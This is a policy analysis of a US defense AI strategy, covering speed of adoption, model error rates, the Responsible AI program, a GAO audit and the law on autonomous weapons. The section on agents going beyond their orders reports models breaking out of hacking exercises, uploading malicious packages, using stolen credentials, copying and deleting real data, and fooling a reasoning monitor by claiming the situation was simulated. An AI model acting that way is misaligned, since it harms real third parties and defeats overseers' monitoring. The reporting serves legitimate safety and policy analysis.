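CSIS explains that after the first day, the need to maintain aircraft and rest crews held the campaign back, and faster software cannot change that need. The original list of targets was also running out, and the military needed time to identify and validate new ones. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, was telling Washington that the list was mostly exhausted, according to Axios's sources as cited by O'Connor.

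But in late November Iran was still attacking US forces, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". This is mainly a criticism of the war plan, since Maven can help find missile launchers but can't determine whether destroying them will make Iran give in.

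Feldstein's point does apply to how Hegseth wants to measure progress. One of his metrics is operational cycle time, and by that metric alone the Minab strike would count as a success, because the site went quickly from a list of candidates to an attack. A better measure would include how many of the places US forces hit were correctly identified in the database. Lewis considers such checks after the fact more important than whether a human or a machine made the decision. Maven already takes in images of the damage, so the Department could probably start by checking a sample of the 13,000 targets.

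## Is moving too slowly riskier than "imperfect alignment"?

In the strategy, Hegseth tells staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which is why he wants the military to measure speed. He does not estimate either risk or say which of two plausible meanings of "alignment" he intends.

In AI research, alignment concerns a model's behavior, including whether it respects its limits, according to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), a post from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). If Hegseth meant this, he was telling the military to put up with AI that sometimes misbehaves. But people in an office are also "aligned" when they agree on a plan, so he may have been telling staff to go ahead before everyone had signed off.

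In this sentence, "alignment" slightly more likely means agreement among offices. The sentence appears in a paragraph about cycle times and adoption rates, which does not otherwise discuss how models behave. Two paragraphs later, Hegseth puts "equities" in quotation marks, a Washington term for the interests that each office wants the others to respect. Courtney also quotes the sentence as an example of the memorandum's cultural message. But people who work on AI will probably think of the research meaning, which concerns whether models behave as intended, and an official who wants to skip a safety test could cite the sentence.

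President Trump's June memorandum offers some protection against that. According to Kane and Chaudhry, one of its four pillars is assurance, which means making AI "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". But the memorandum doesn't make any office responsible for assurance or fund it.

Hegseth's sentence is mostly sound as advice about offices, because files that sit in a queue for months do not make anyone safer. The danger is that an office that objects may know something the others don't, as the analyst who noticed changes at the Minab site in 2019 did. The sentence is much bolder as a claim about AI systems, and it needs an argument.

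### The Department's case

Hegseth does not set out his reasoning step by step, but the strategy contains four premises:

1. Military AI is a race and will remain one for the foreseeable future.
2. The advantage goes to whoever learns fastest.
3. Delay has a cost, because troops have to fight with worse tools.
4. The Department can correct errors while people use the systems.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows fairly naturally, because every day of waiting does some harm, while an error takes only the effort needed to fix it. The argument depends most on the premise that errors can be corrected. If some errors are permanent, the Department has to weigh them against the harm from delay, and Hegseth gives no figures for that comparison.

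There is a good case for Hegseth's view. In the strategy, the Department of War counts two decades of combat data among America's main advantages and says no other military can replicate it. That data is of little use until someone builds tools with it. Hegseth also expects that failures will speed up learning, and he describes frontier models as becoming "smarter and more robust every day". If he is right about the models, an office that keeps last year's version out of caution is using a less reliable model.

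Recent test results show how quickly an approved model can fall behind. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, released a new version of its general index on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57. Three weeks later, Opus 5.5 was fourth. By then, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). That saving alone is a strong reason for a Department short of computing power to update.

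People can also do harm by ignoring a machine. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

### Is it a race, and how fast is China?

Annett and Giordano (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that other states are developing ideas of "intelligentized warfare", in which AI is part of every kind of operation. They think this puts real pressure on American forces to keep up, partly to keep deterrence credible. But they warn that the same pressure can make institutions less willing to evaluate a system deeply or reconsider a plan.

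The clearest public evidence of China's pace comes from commercial models. The October index ranked the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, although its maker had not yet released the files. It scored 46, which put it 12 points behind the best closed model, and the gap between the best open and closed models had previously been 3 points. This suggests that American companies are ahead, though a Chinese company could have a stronger closed model. The scores also don't measure how much Chinese troops use AI or how well it works for them. A military that uses a slightly weaker model everywhere could benefit more than one that uses the best model in only a few offices.

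A lead in AI gives the Department time to test models, although Hegseth could fairly argue that the United States will waste its lead if the military adopts them slowly. If American models are several months ahead, the Department can spend two weeks on testing and still have the better model.

China has also publicly called for keeping weapon systems under human control, in a 2021 paper for a UN arms conference. In November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Governments have reasons to sound careful, so these statements are weak evidence of what the Chinese military does, but they do suggest that some limits are in both countries' interest. If both sides skip the same safety test to gain a month, neither gains a lead and both end up with less reliable weapons.

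### Being first, or spreading it widely?

Kane and Chaudhry argue that military competition depends more on how broadly a force adopts a technology than on who fields the most advanced version first. The history of tanks offers some support. Britain was the first country to use them, in 1916, but in 1940 Germany overran France with fewer tanks than its opponents had, partly because it had put radios in its tanks and trained whole divisions to fight around them.

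Hegseth wants to spread AI widely, through GenAI.mil and the fast-follow projects, and to have the newest model, through the 30-day target. For most staff, having the newest model is probably less important than wide adoption. Most do not seem to use AI every day, and a model that is one month newer does not help them if they need training, better data or a tool that fits their job.

Testing can help a technology spread. Courtney says the services have not agreed on how many test cases are enough. If they did, they could accept each other's results. Kane and Chaudhry add that if nobody has worked out how a model fails, troops learn to distrust it and then avoid it in the field. A rushed release could therefore slow adoption, even if it speeds up deployment.

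Hegseth's premise that learning speed decides the race is probably true, but it doesn't favor moving fast as clearly as he suggests. An organization learns from its errors only if it finds them. In the strategy, he asks for metrics on speed, use and mission impact, but not for a count of errors. If learning speed does decide the race, one of the Department's main measurements should be how long it takes to discover its mistakes.

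### How often are current models wrong?

The hallucination rates that Kane and Chaudhry cite come from a 2025 benchmark, but the November 2026 results also vary widely. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model that does not know the answer to a factual question guesses wrongly instead of admitting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 59 percent of the time. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), an article on a small AI news site, puts the rate for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 4.2 percent.

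These rates cover only the questions a model does not answer correctly. Suppose two models each answer 60 percent of questions correctly. The one with a rate of 59 percent would get about 24 percent of all questions wrong, and the one with a rate of 4.2 percent would get less than 2 percent wrong. An intelligence analyst who looks up facts might do better with a less capable model that declines to answer instead of guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in correct answers, so knowledge and caution do not always improve together.

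Updates can also make a model worse at particular tasks. GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points below its predecessor on an index of coding work, mainly because it more often omitted key facts when answering questions about software. A team that used the old version for this work would have gotten somewhat worse results by switching within 30 days, even though the new version was better overall.

Some errors have hardly become rarer. When programmers ask a model for code, the answer sometimes includes a software package that does not exist. An attacker can then publish a malicious package under that name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that five models invented between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned, so the best of them did about as well as the best model of 2024. These five were not the strongest models of 2026, so the newest ones may do better.

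Even good AI drafts still need editing. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two best on Epoch's own index, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

### When an agent goes beyond its orders

AI agents can cause more damage than chatbots because they can take actions. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential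 from one of them to get into a security company's database.

In an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7's fictional target shared a name with a real company. The model recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, then copied the company's user data and deleted records. A military agent ordered to disable an enemy network could make the same mistake.

Anthropic found that the models pursued their assigned task recklessly and explained away evidence that the systems were real. It found no sign that they had goals of their own or tried to hide what they did. Anthropic thinks such recklessness is unlikely in ordinary use, and the filters in its commercial products would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. But a military hacking unit would probably need a model without those filters, since it could hardly use one that refuses to hack.

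When Anthropic recreated one of the exercises in a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 33 percent for the newer Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in normal work, since the test was designed to provoke bad behavior and the models were right when they concluded that the situation was fake. The comparison between models is more useful. It partly supports Hegseth, because a force still using Mythos 5 would have gained a lot from a quick update. But the older Opus 4.6 had a rate of only 21 percent, so an earlier update from that model to Mythos 5 would have made things much worse. The Department therefore can't judge from the release date alone whether an update will be an improvement.

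The problem extends beyond one company. In a separate AISI exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of that case for AISI, reports similar results in other companies' models. The Department has stopped buying Claude, but it cannot assume the replacements are free of this fault.

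### Would anyone notice in time?

Hegseth's plan to correct errors as they arise in use assumes that someone will notice them. Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that its models could behave this badly. One of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August, after a search of about 141,000 records had missed it. Anthropic then had to search 481 million records to be reasonably sure that there were no others. If a leading AI company needs seven months to find such a case in its own records, the Department should not expect its users to report every serious error within days.

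Automatic monitoring helps, but it can fail. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in its incident. The model had written that everything was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When the monitor ran without the written reasoning, it flagged about half of the actions. Other monitors that Anthropic had built specifically to stop break-outs caught the behavior reliably.

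UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "alignment is not solved" and treats oversight as more important for that reason. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in one pre-release test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than it would in real work, which makes good test results less reassuring.

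AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behavior that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. But the trend is a problem for Hegseth's argument, because he expects the Department to check models less before release and correct them afterwards, and checking them afterwards is becoming harder.

### Do people defer to machines?

The Department's other safeguard is the person who reviews what the AI proposes. Kahn and colleagues tested this safeguard on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which the researchers attributed either to an AI or to a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022.

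In the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as knowledge of AI. That is encouraging for military training, although cadets still switched after about one in twelve wrong recommendations.

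Both groups also rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, according to the researchers. If that figure is right, troops ignore good advice far more often than they follow bad advice, which would support Hegseth's case. But the researchers counted everyone who kept their first answer as having rejected the advice. This probably includes people whose first answer already agreed with the AI, judging by the number of rounds, so the true figure should be lower.

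The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when they described it as still undergoing tests (4.6 percent). The public hardly distinguished between the two. Trained people can evidently use information about a system's reliability, but only if someone has tested the system first.

Deference is probably worse in a real targeting cell than in this experiment, because the cell's members may work for weeks with a system that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people follow more bad advice from automation that is consistently accurate than from automation whose accuracy varies. Better models could therefore make reviewers less careful about the errors that remain. The experiment also could not measure what happens when a system fails to raise an alarm,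 which seems closer to what reportedly happened before the Minab strike.

### Memos and targets

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) makes the general point that an agent can do more harm when it has more access and its task has higher stakes. Some invented numbers illustrate how much this matters for Hegseth's claim.

Suppose one tool drafts 1,000 memos a month and another proposes 1,000 targets a month. Each makes 40 errors a month, and reviewers catch 36, so four get through. An extra month of testing before release would halve the number of errors.

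If the drafting tool saves an hour per memo and each missed error takes five hours to fix, the office gains 980 hours in the first month by releasing the tool at once. Testing it first would save ten hours in every later month, so it would take about eight years to make up for the delay. The office should release the tool now and fix it as it goes.

For the targeting tool, the four missed errors are attacks on the wrong places. Testing would prevent two of them every month, and no later update can undo them. Whether to wait depends on how well people do the job without the tool:

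- If officers working without it would attack ten wrong places per 1,000 targets, a month of waiting means six more wrong attacks. The tested version would need three months to make up for that.
- If they would attack only two wrong places, an early release doubles the number of wrong attacks.
- If the country is at peace, nobody is being attacked, and waiting costs little.

Moving quickly can therefore be safer even for weapons, but the Department cannot know that without measuring both the tool and the people it would help. The example also assumes that the number of targets stays the same. If a faster tool leads commanders to attack ten times as many places, four wrong attacks become 40 at the same error rate. But a slow staff may find a missile launcher only after it has fired, and people can die because of that delay too.

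### Where the claim holds

Hegseth is right that moving too slowly is the greater risk in most office work. Drafts, searches and summaries for internal use are easy to check and correct, so a long approval process does more harm than good. He can also be right during a war. A unit whose jammer no longer works against enemy drones should probably accept a software update that engineers tested for only one afternoon, because the alternative is no protection.

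The claim is wrong where an error is permanent or likely to go unnoticed. This includes target selection, agents that can enter or change other people's systems, and intelligence summaries that nobody compares with the original material. In these cases, a few weeks' delay in peacetime usually does little harm, while a bad release could kill civilians or mislead commanders for months. The Department could still move quickly by testing such tools alongside the existing method, without giving the tools authority to act, and comparing the results.

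Hegseth ranks the risks the same way for a chatbot that writes memos and for agents that support a strike, and he leaves each office to decide how much imperfection is too much.

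## What happened to the Department's Responsible AI program?

Since 2021 the Department has run a Responsible AI program meant to help offices decide how much imperfection they can accept in a system. It builds on the five ethical principles of 2020, which say that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Hegseth kept the name in his strategy but used it mainly for a rule about which models the Department may buy. In October 2026 GAO reported that the program was understaffed and that almost half of its tasks were unfinished.

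### From five principles to 64 tasks

The principles are too general to apply directly. A team that builds software for predicting engine failures learns from them that the software should be reliable, but not how many failures it may miss or who has to check. In May 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks therefore set six "foundational tenets", which are areas where the Department had work to do before staff could follow the principles:

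- Governance: each component has people and procedures for overseeing AI.
- Warfighter trust: training, testing and monitoring show troops when they can rely on a system.
- Product and acquisition lifecycle: staff manage a system's risks from design to retirement.
- Requirements validation: the formal requirements for a new system include Responsible AI.
- Ecosystem: the Department works with allies, universities and companies on shared standards.
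- Workforce: the Department recruits and trains people who can do all this.

The June 2022 implementation pathway divided the tenets into 64 tasks, called "lines of effort", and assigned each task to an office. According to GAO, the CDAO provides guidance and policy, while the components carry out the tasks with their own staff and money. One of the first tasks they finished was appointing a Responsible AI lead in each component.

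Suppose the Army wants software that recognizes vehicles in drone video. Under the requirements tenet, the Army would write down how often the software must be right in fog and how an operator can switch it off. Testers would then check both points, operators would learn the software's limits, and someone would watch for new errors once it was in use. Without the written requirements, the testers would have no definite standard to test against.

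### What did Hegseth put under the name?

The Department of War's strategy has one paragraph on Responsible AI, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", in which Hegseth makes two demands about models.

Hegseth first rules out models with ideological "tuning" that "interferes with their ability to provide objectively truthful responses". Tuning is the further training that turns a raw model into a usable product. Companies use it to make a model follow instructions, admit uncertainty or refuse certain requests, and each of these involves a choice about what a good answer looks like. Hegseth can't mean to ban all tuning, since that would rule out every commercial chatbot, but he does not explain how to tell ideological tuning from the ordinary kind.

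He also wants models free of any company rules for customers, known as usage policies, that could limit lawful military uses. To enforce this, he ordered that contracts include the any-lawful-use clause.

Both demands concern what a company does to a model or writes into its terms. The 2020 principles mostly concern what the Department's own people do, such as testing a system, understanding its methods and being able to switch it off. Hegseth's paragraph mentions none of these, so a model could meet both demands and still be too inaccurate for its job. His second demand also makes the Department's rules more important, because once a company stops forbidding a use, only the law and those rules can prevent it.

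### Are the 2020 principles still in force?

As far as public documents show, the Department's AI ethical principles are still in force. Hegseth did not withdraw them, and the Department has not announced a replacement. The program built on them also continued after January. In April 2026 the CDAO was still recording progress on the 64 tasks, and in October the Department agreed to GAO's recommendations for repairing the program.

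Other evidence is weaker. In March 2026 a Department of the Air Force web page still presented the 2021 memorandum and the 2022 pathway, but agencies often forget to update such pages. In December 2025 the White House budget office cited the pathway as existing guidance for national security systems. That shows the administration accepted the pathway a month before the strategy, but not that it still did afterwards.

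The principles have little protection, however. Hegseth ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, so older rules that conflict with it should change. This work seems unfinished, since CDAO officials told GAO that their Policy Branch "plans to develop new or adjust existing AI policy". The branch also compares actual uses of AI with the current rules to find gaps and safety problems.

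President Trump's June memorandum may lead to larger changes. It orders a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails on military AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026). The tenets and the pathway date from Joe Biden's presidency, but Mark Esper adopted the principles in Trump's first term. A revision could therefore keep the principles but remove the tasks, leaving no one assigned to put the principles into practice.

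Of the five principles, "equitable" is the most at risk, because it calls for minimizing unintended bias and Hegseth's paragraph begins with an attack on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The two need not conflict, since unintended bias can be a technical fault. For example, a face-recognition camera at a base gate might fail more often for women than for men, and more training images might fix it. But an official who has read Hegseth's paragraph may hesitate to order a test that compares men and women.

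Hegseth's silence causes a similar problem with weapons. Defense One notes that he did not explicitly drop the Department's preference for human control over the use of force, and warns that commanders may interpret that preference differently or ignore it. A sentence confirming that the principles still applied would have reduced that risk without slowing the Department down.

### What is an objective model?

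Hegseth gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" and made them a primary criterion for buying models. His wording closely follows Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which Trump signed on 23 July 2025. Trump set two principles for the large language models that agencies buy:

- Truth-seeking: a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
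- Ideological neutrality: a model is nonpartisan, and its developers do not deliberately build political judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

The budget office turned the unbiased AI principles into purchasing rules in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable. Hegseth makes no such exception, so his demand for objectivity extends to intelligence and targeting.

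Parts of the first principle are fairly easy to measure, for example with the Artificial Analysis test described above, which counts wrong guesses. Leading models differ widely on that test, and this probably matters more to an intelligence analyst than how the models answer questions about American politics.

Neutrality is harder to test. One method Vought mentions uses pairs of prompts on political topics. For a military version, a tester could describe a missile strike on a power station twice, once by Russian and once by American forces, and ask whether it was lawful. If the facts are the same, the answers should be too. But equal treatment is not always truthful. Suppose two politicians each make ten claims about crime, and three of the first politician's are false but only one of the second's. An accurate model would correct the first politician more often, and a test that only counts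 corrections would make the model look biased.

Testers can't look up the answers to many military questions. Mark Dalton, a technology policy director at a free-market think tank, asks in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* what objectivity means when a model assesses an enemy's intentions or recommends which targets to attack first. He thinks Hegseth mixed up a legitimate technical need with politics.

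A model's assessment of an enemy's intentions is a forecast, which the Department can check later. If the model gives 100 events a 20 percent chance each, about 20 of them should happen. But the order of targets also depends on what a commander wants to achieve and how much risk to civilians they will accept. A model can calculate the consequences of each choice, but no benchmark can establish which choice is objectively right.

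Civil-liberties groups object to the White House principles for a similar reason. In August, the privacy organization EPIC (2026) and three other groups called them "ill-defined" and asked the government's central purchasing agency to drop them from its draft terms for language models. The objection is stronger for neutrality than for truth-seeking. Both are vague, but testers can turn much of truth-seeking into questions with right and wrong answers.

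### Did the CDAO meet the April deadline?

The benchmarks were due on 9 April 2026, and none appear to be public. Dalton had called 90 days "unrealistic for such a fundamentally difficult challenge". The CDAO may have written benchmarks for internal use, but companies would need to know about a primary buying criterion before they could meet it.

In March the government was still asking companies for ideas on how to evaluate models. ExecutiveGov describes the project, "Mystic Depot", as a system for testing newly released models against benchmarks for particular missions. It would also test whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. The request suggests that the government lacked some of the equipment for running political neutrality benchmarks a month before they were due. It does not show that the CDAO missed its deadline, because Mystic Depot would test performance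 rather than neutrality.

Better evidence came on 20 October, when John Tenaglia, who heads contracting policy at the Pentagon, sent out guidance on buying unbiased AI. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three document templates but no benchmark from the CDAO. The guidance would have been the natural place to tell buyers to use a finished benchmark, so the CDAO probably missed the deadline.

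### What does the October guidance require?

Tenaglia tells buyers that they must comply with the White House principles but may adapt the wording to the purpose and risk of each purchase. The templates cover three steps:

1. The office that needs the model chooses how much information to demand from the supplier.
2. The invitation to bidders lists the documents they must submit.
3. The contract makes the principles part of the work that the supplier has to deliver.

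Vought's rules set the minimum for the second step. An agency must ask for the developer's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, material on using the model properly, and a way for users to report biased answers. For a riskier use, the agency can also ask about tuning, content filters, bias tests, training done abroad and changes made to satisfy foreign regulations. It can also ask for the system prompt, which would have been relevant when xAI's edit to Grok's prompt led it to praise Hitler. Vought tells agencies to write contracts they can end if a supplier refuses to correct a violation.

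In some cases the guidance would work as ordinary quality control. For example, an Army depot buying a model to summarize repair reports would probably ask for the minimum, since the reports contain little politics. If a mechanic noticed and reported that the summaries kept leaving out a certain kind of fault, the depot could argue that the model was not truthful.

The guidance is less ambitious than Hegseth's order. A benchmark would let the Department compare models by running the same test on each. If the Department relies on documents instead, it depends largely on what companies report about themselves, and two companies may have tested for bias in different ways. Vought also advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior.

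Through these documents, a rule meant to prevent "woke AI" may still give the Department some of the information that its ethics program had trouble getting. A model summary often covers how the company trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored on tests, which is close to what the "traceable" principle of 2020 requires. An Air Force official told GAO that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a detailed summary of the audit on a small news site.

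The templates came more than seven months after 11 March 2026, Vought's deadline for agencies to update their purchasing policies. His memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### What did GAO find?

GAO began its audit in September 2024, after a Senate committee asked for a review of the Responsible AI guidance, and published the results on 14 October 2026 as report GAO-27-107837. The auditors interviewed officials and sent questions to ten components: the five military services within the Department, three agencies (Defense Intelligence, National Geospatial-Intelligence and Defense Threat Reduction), Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each component answered about one use of AI, and the uses ranged from automatic target recognition to AI agents.

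The survey covered less than 3 percent of the 378 uses of AI that the Department had reported by February 2026, and CDAO officials thought the real number of uses was higher. GAO warns that the answers do not represent the Department as a whole.

| Finding | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Components that said no requirement for their system matched the tenets | 4 of 10 | June to August 2025 |
| Components unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs | 3 of 10 | June to August 2025 |
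| Components that had not identified operational risks | 4 of 10 | June to August 2025 |
| Responsible AI posts that the CDAO had filled | 3 of 10 | February 2026 |
| Tasks in the pathway still unfinished | 29 of 64 | April 2026 |

The survey results come from EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The first result is serious if taken at face value, because developers build to the requirements and testers check against them. But some of the four systems may have had an accuracy requirement that nobody thought of as "Responsible AI". NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) goes a little further than these answers, which show gaps in planning. A system with poor paperwork can still work well.

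The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because three of the ten components did not know whether anyone would keep checking the system's outputs after deployment. The other seven said someone would. Hegseth's case for speed assumes that the Department will find and correct errors while people use the systems, which is hard for a component that does not know whether anyone is checking.

GAO found more progress on governance, where all ten components had taken at least one step. In their guidance, nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to do so, but only seven had specified oversight activities or begun to. At least two therefore had a body, or a plan for one, but no specified oversight activities.

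The Department has also been slow to complete the 64 tasks. It finished 35 of them in the 46 months between June 2022 and April 2026. At that rate it would finish the rest in mid-2029, but they will probably take longer because organizations tend to do the easy tasks first.

### Which gaps are older than the strategy?

GAO's survey of the Department's components closed on 14 August 2025, almost five months before Hegseth signed the strategy, so it is more useful as a baseline than for judging him. GAO could learn more about the strategy's effect by asking the same components the same questions again.

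The program's main forum, the Responsible AI Working Council, had already stopped meeting under Biden. The council has brought the Department's components together since 2021 to solve shared problems, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said they had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk. Both sound like reasonable uses of their time, which suggests the office had too few people to write guidance and hold meetings at once.

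Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work on the pathway, and the Air Force struggled to find out how other components were organizing their oversight.

The staffing problem also began before the strategy. A 2023 memorandum gave the CDAO ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during the restructuring that followed the office's move in August 2025. The Department has at least 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each of the three staff members. The components are supposed to do most of the work themselves, so the three do not have to review every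 system, but they can't give much help to an office that has a problem.

Hegseth ordered every component to use special hiring powers to fill AI jobs faster, yet the CDAO did not expect to fill seven existing posts. He also required the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive safeguards, to meet monthly, while the council that helps offices apply safeguards still had no fixed meeting schedule when GAO finished its audit.

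### What did GAO recommend?

GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council that sets out members' roles and how often they meet, and that it address the program's staff shortage. The Department agreed to both recommendations by email. GAO lists them as open and gives no completion date. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Department to carry out older recommendations on AI.

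A charter could be a few pages long, so the Department has little reason to delay it. GAO warns that without one, the council "is at risk of lapsing again". The staffing recommendation will be harder to carry out because it depends on a restructuring whose results are not public.

### Does trust speed adoption?

GAO, following the 2022 pathway, presents Responsible AI as a way to adopt AI faster. The pathway argued that trustworthy systems overcome "uncertainty and hesitancy" among their intended users. CDAO officials similarly described the Responsible AI Division's job as speeding up adoption through rigorous testing and monitoring while removing unnecessary rules. By that description, the division shares much of Hegseth's purpose.

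The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* also defends the Department's guardrails, including human oversight, as protection against catastrophic risks. It argues that procurement desperately needs reform and that AI could draft contracts in hours instead of weeks. The long waits for security approval fit this view, since cutting the Responsible AI staff would not make it easier to find the right form or official.

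The argument about trust is weak for office software, though. GenAI.mil spread quickly without published error rates. People will try a chatbot if their boss tells them to and a mistake would waste only a few minutes.

Trust probably matters more in combat, where a soldier who doubts a system can ignore it. The West Point cadets described above changed their answers more often when they thought their adviser was well tested. The experiment was short, but it supports GAO's point that evidence of testing affects whether people use a system's advice.

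Such evidence may be hardest to produce for the systems where it matters most. The Marine Corps told GAO that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where the Department does much of its intelligence and targeting work.

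## What does "any lawful use" allow?

The any-lawful-use clause lets the Department use a supplier's model for every purpose the law permits, whatever the supplier's own rules are. The law forbids less than many people would expect in the two areas that caused the most conflict, autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. Some of the main limits there are rules that the Department or the president can rewrite.

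### What does the clause replace?

A company's usage policy binds a military customer when the contract includes it. For example, if an Army office signs a contract that includes a policy against tracking people without their consent, it would break the contract by using the model for such tracking, even if no law forbids it. The company could then end the service.

Companies also enforce their policies by training models to refuse certain requests or by running filters that block them. For example, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritize targets for drone strikes.

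Companies can also change these policies, so they were never a stable protection. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped a similar ban a year later, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). In July 2025 the CDAO (2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic would not give up its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Department excluded it.

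*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) argues that Hegseth's demand for models free of usage policies goes beyond contract wording and could include refusals built into a model. A company might remove every restriction from its contract and still deliver a model that won't plan an air strike. The strategy suggests that the Department would not want such a model, but a clause about permitted uses does not clearly require the company to change it.

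Many of the department's AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal purchasing rules, so the two sides negotiate the limits on use and how to settle disputes. If a model reaches the military inside another company's product, as Claude did in Palantir's Maven, the developer's rights may depend on its deal with that company instead.

### Does the law forbid autonomous weapons?

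No treaty or act of Congress bans autonomous weapons as such. Governments have discussed international rules since 2013 but have not agreed on a definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

The law of armed conflict still applies to autonomous weapons, as it does to every weapon. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. A drone that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer would therefore be unlawful to release over a village, but it might be lawful against warships far out at sea. Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* adds that Article 36 of a protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons before using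 them. The United States has not ratified that protocol, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

The American rules written specifically for autonomy are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. The directive sorts weapons by who chooses the target:

- An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.
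- An operator-supervised weapon can do the same, but a person watches and can stop it.
- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

The directive doesn't ban the first kind. It requires senior officials to review certain weapons, mainly highly autonomous ones that can kill. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed this review. Either no program had met the criteria or the Department had granted waivers. Congress has since added a section on notification of such waivers to the annual defense act (U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

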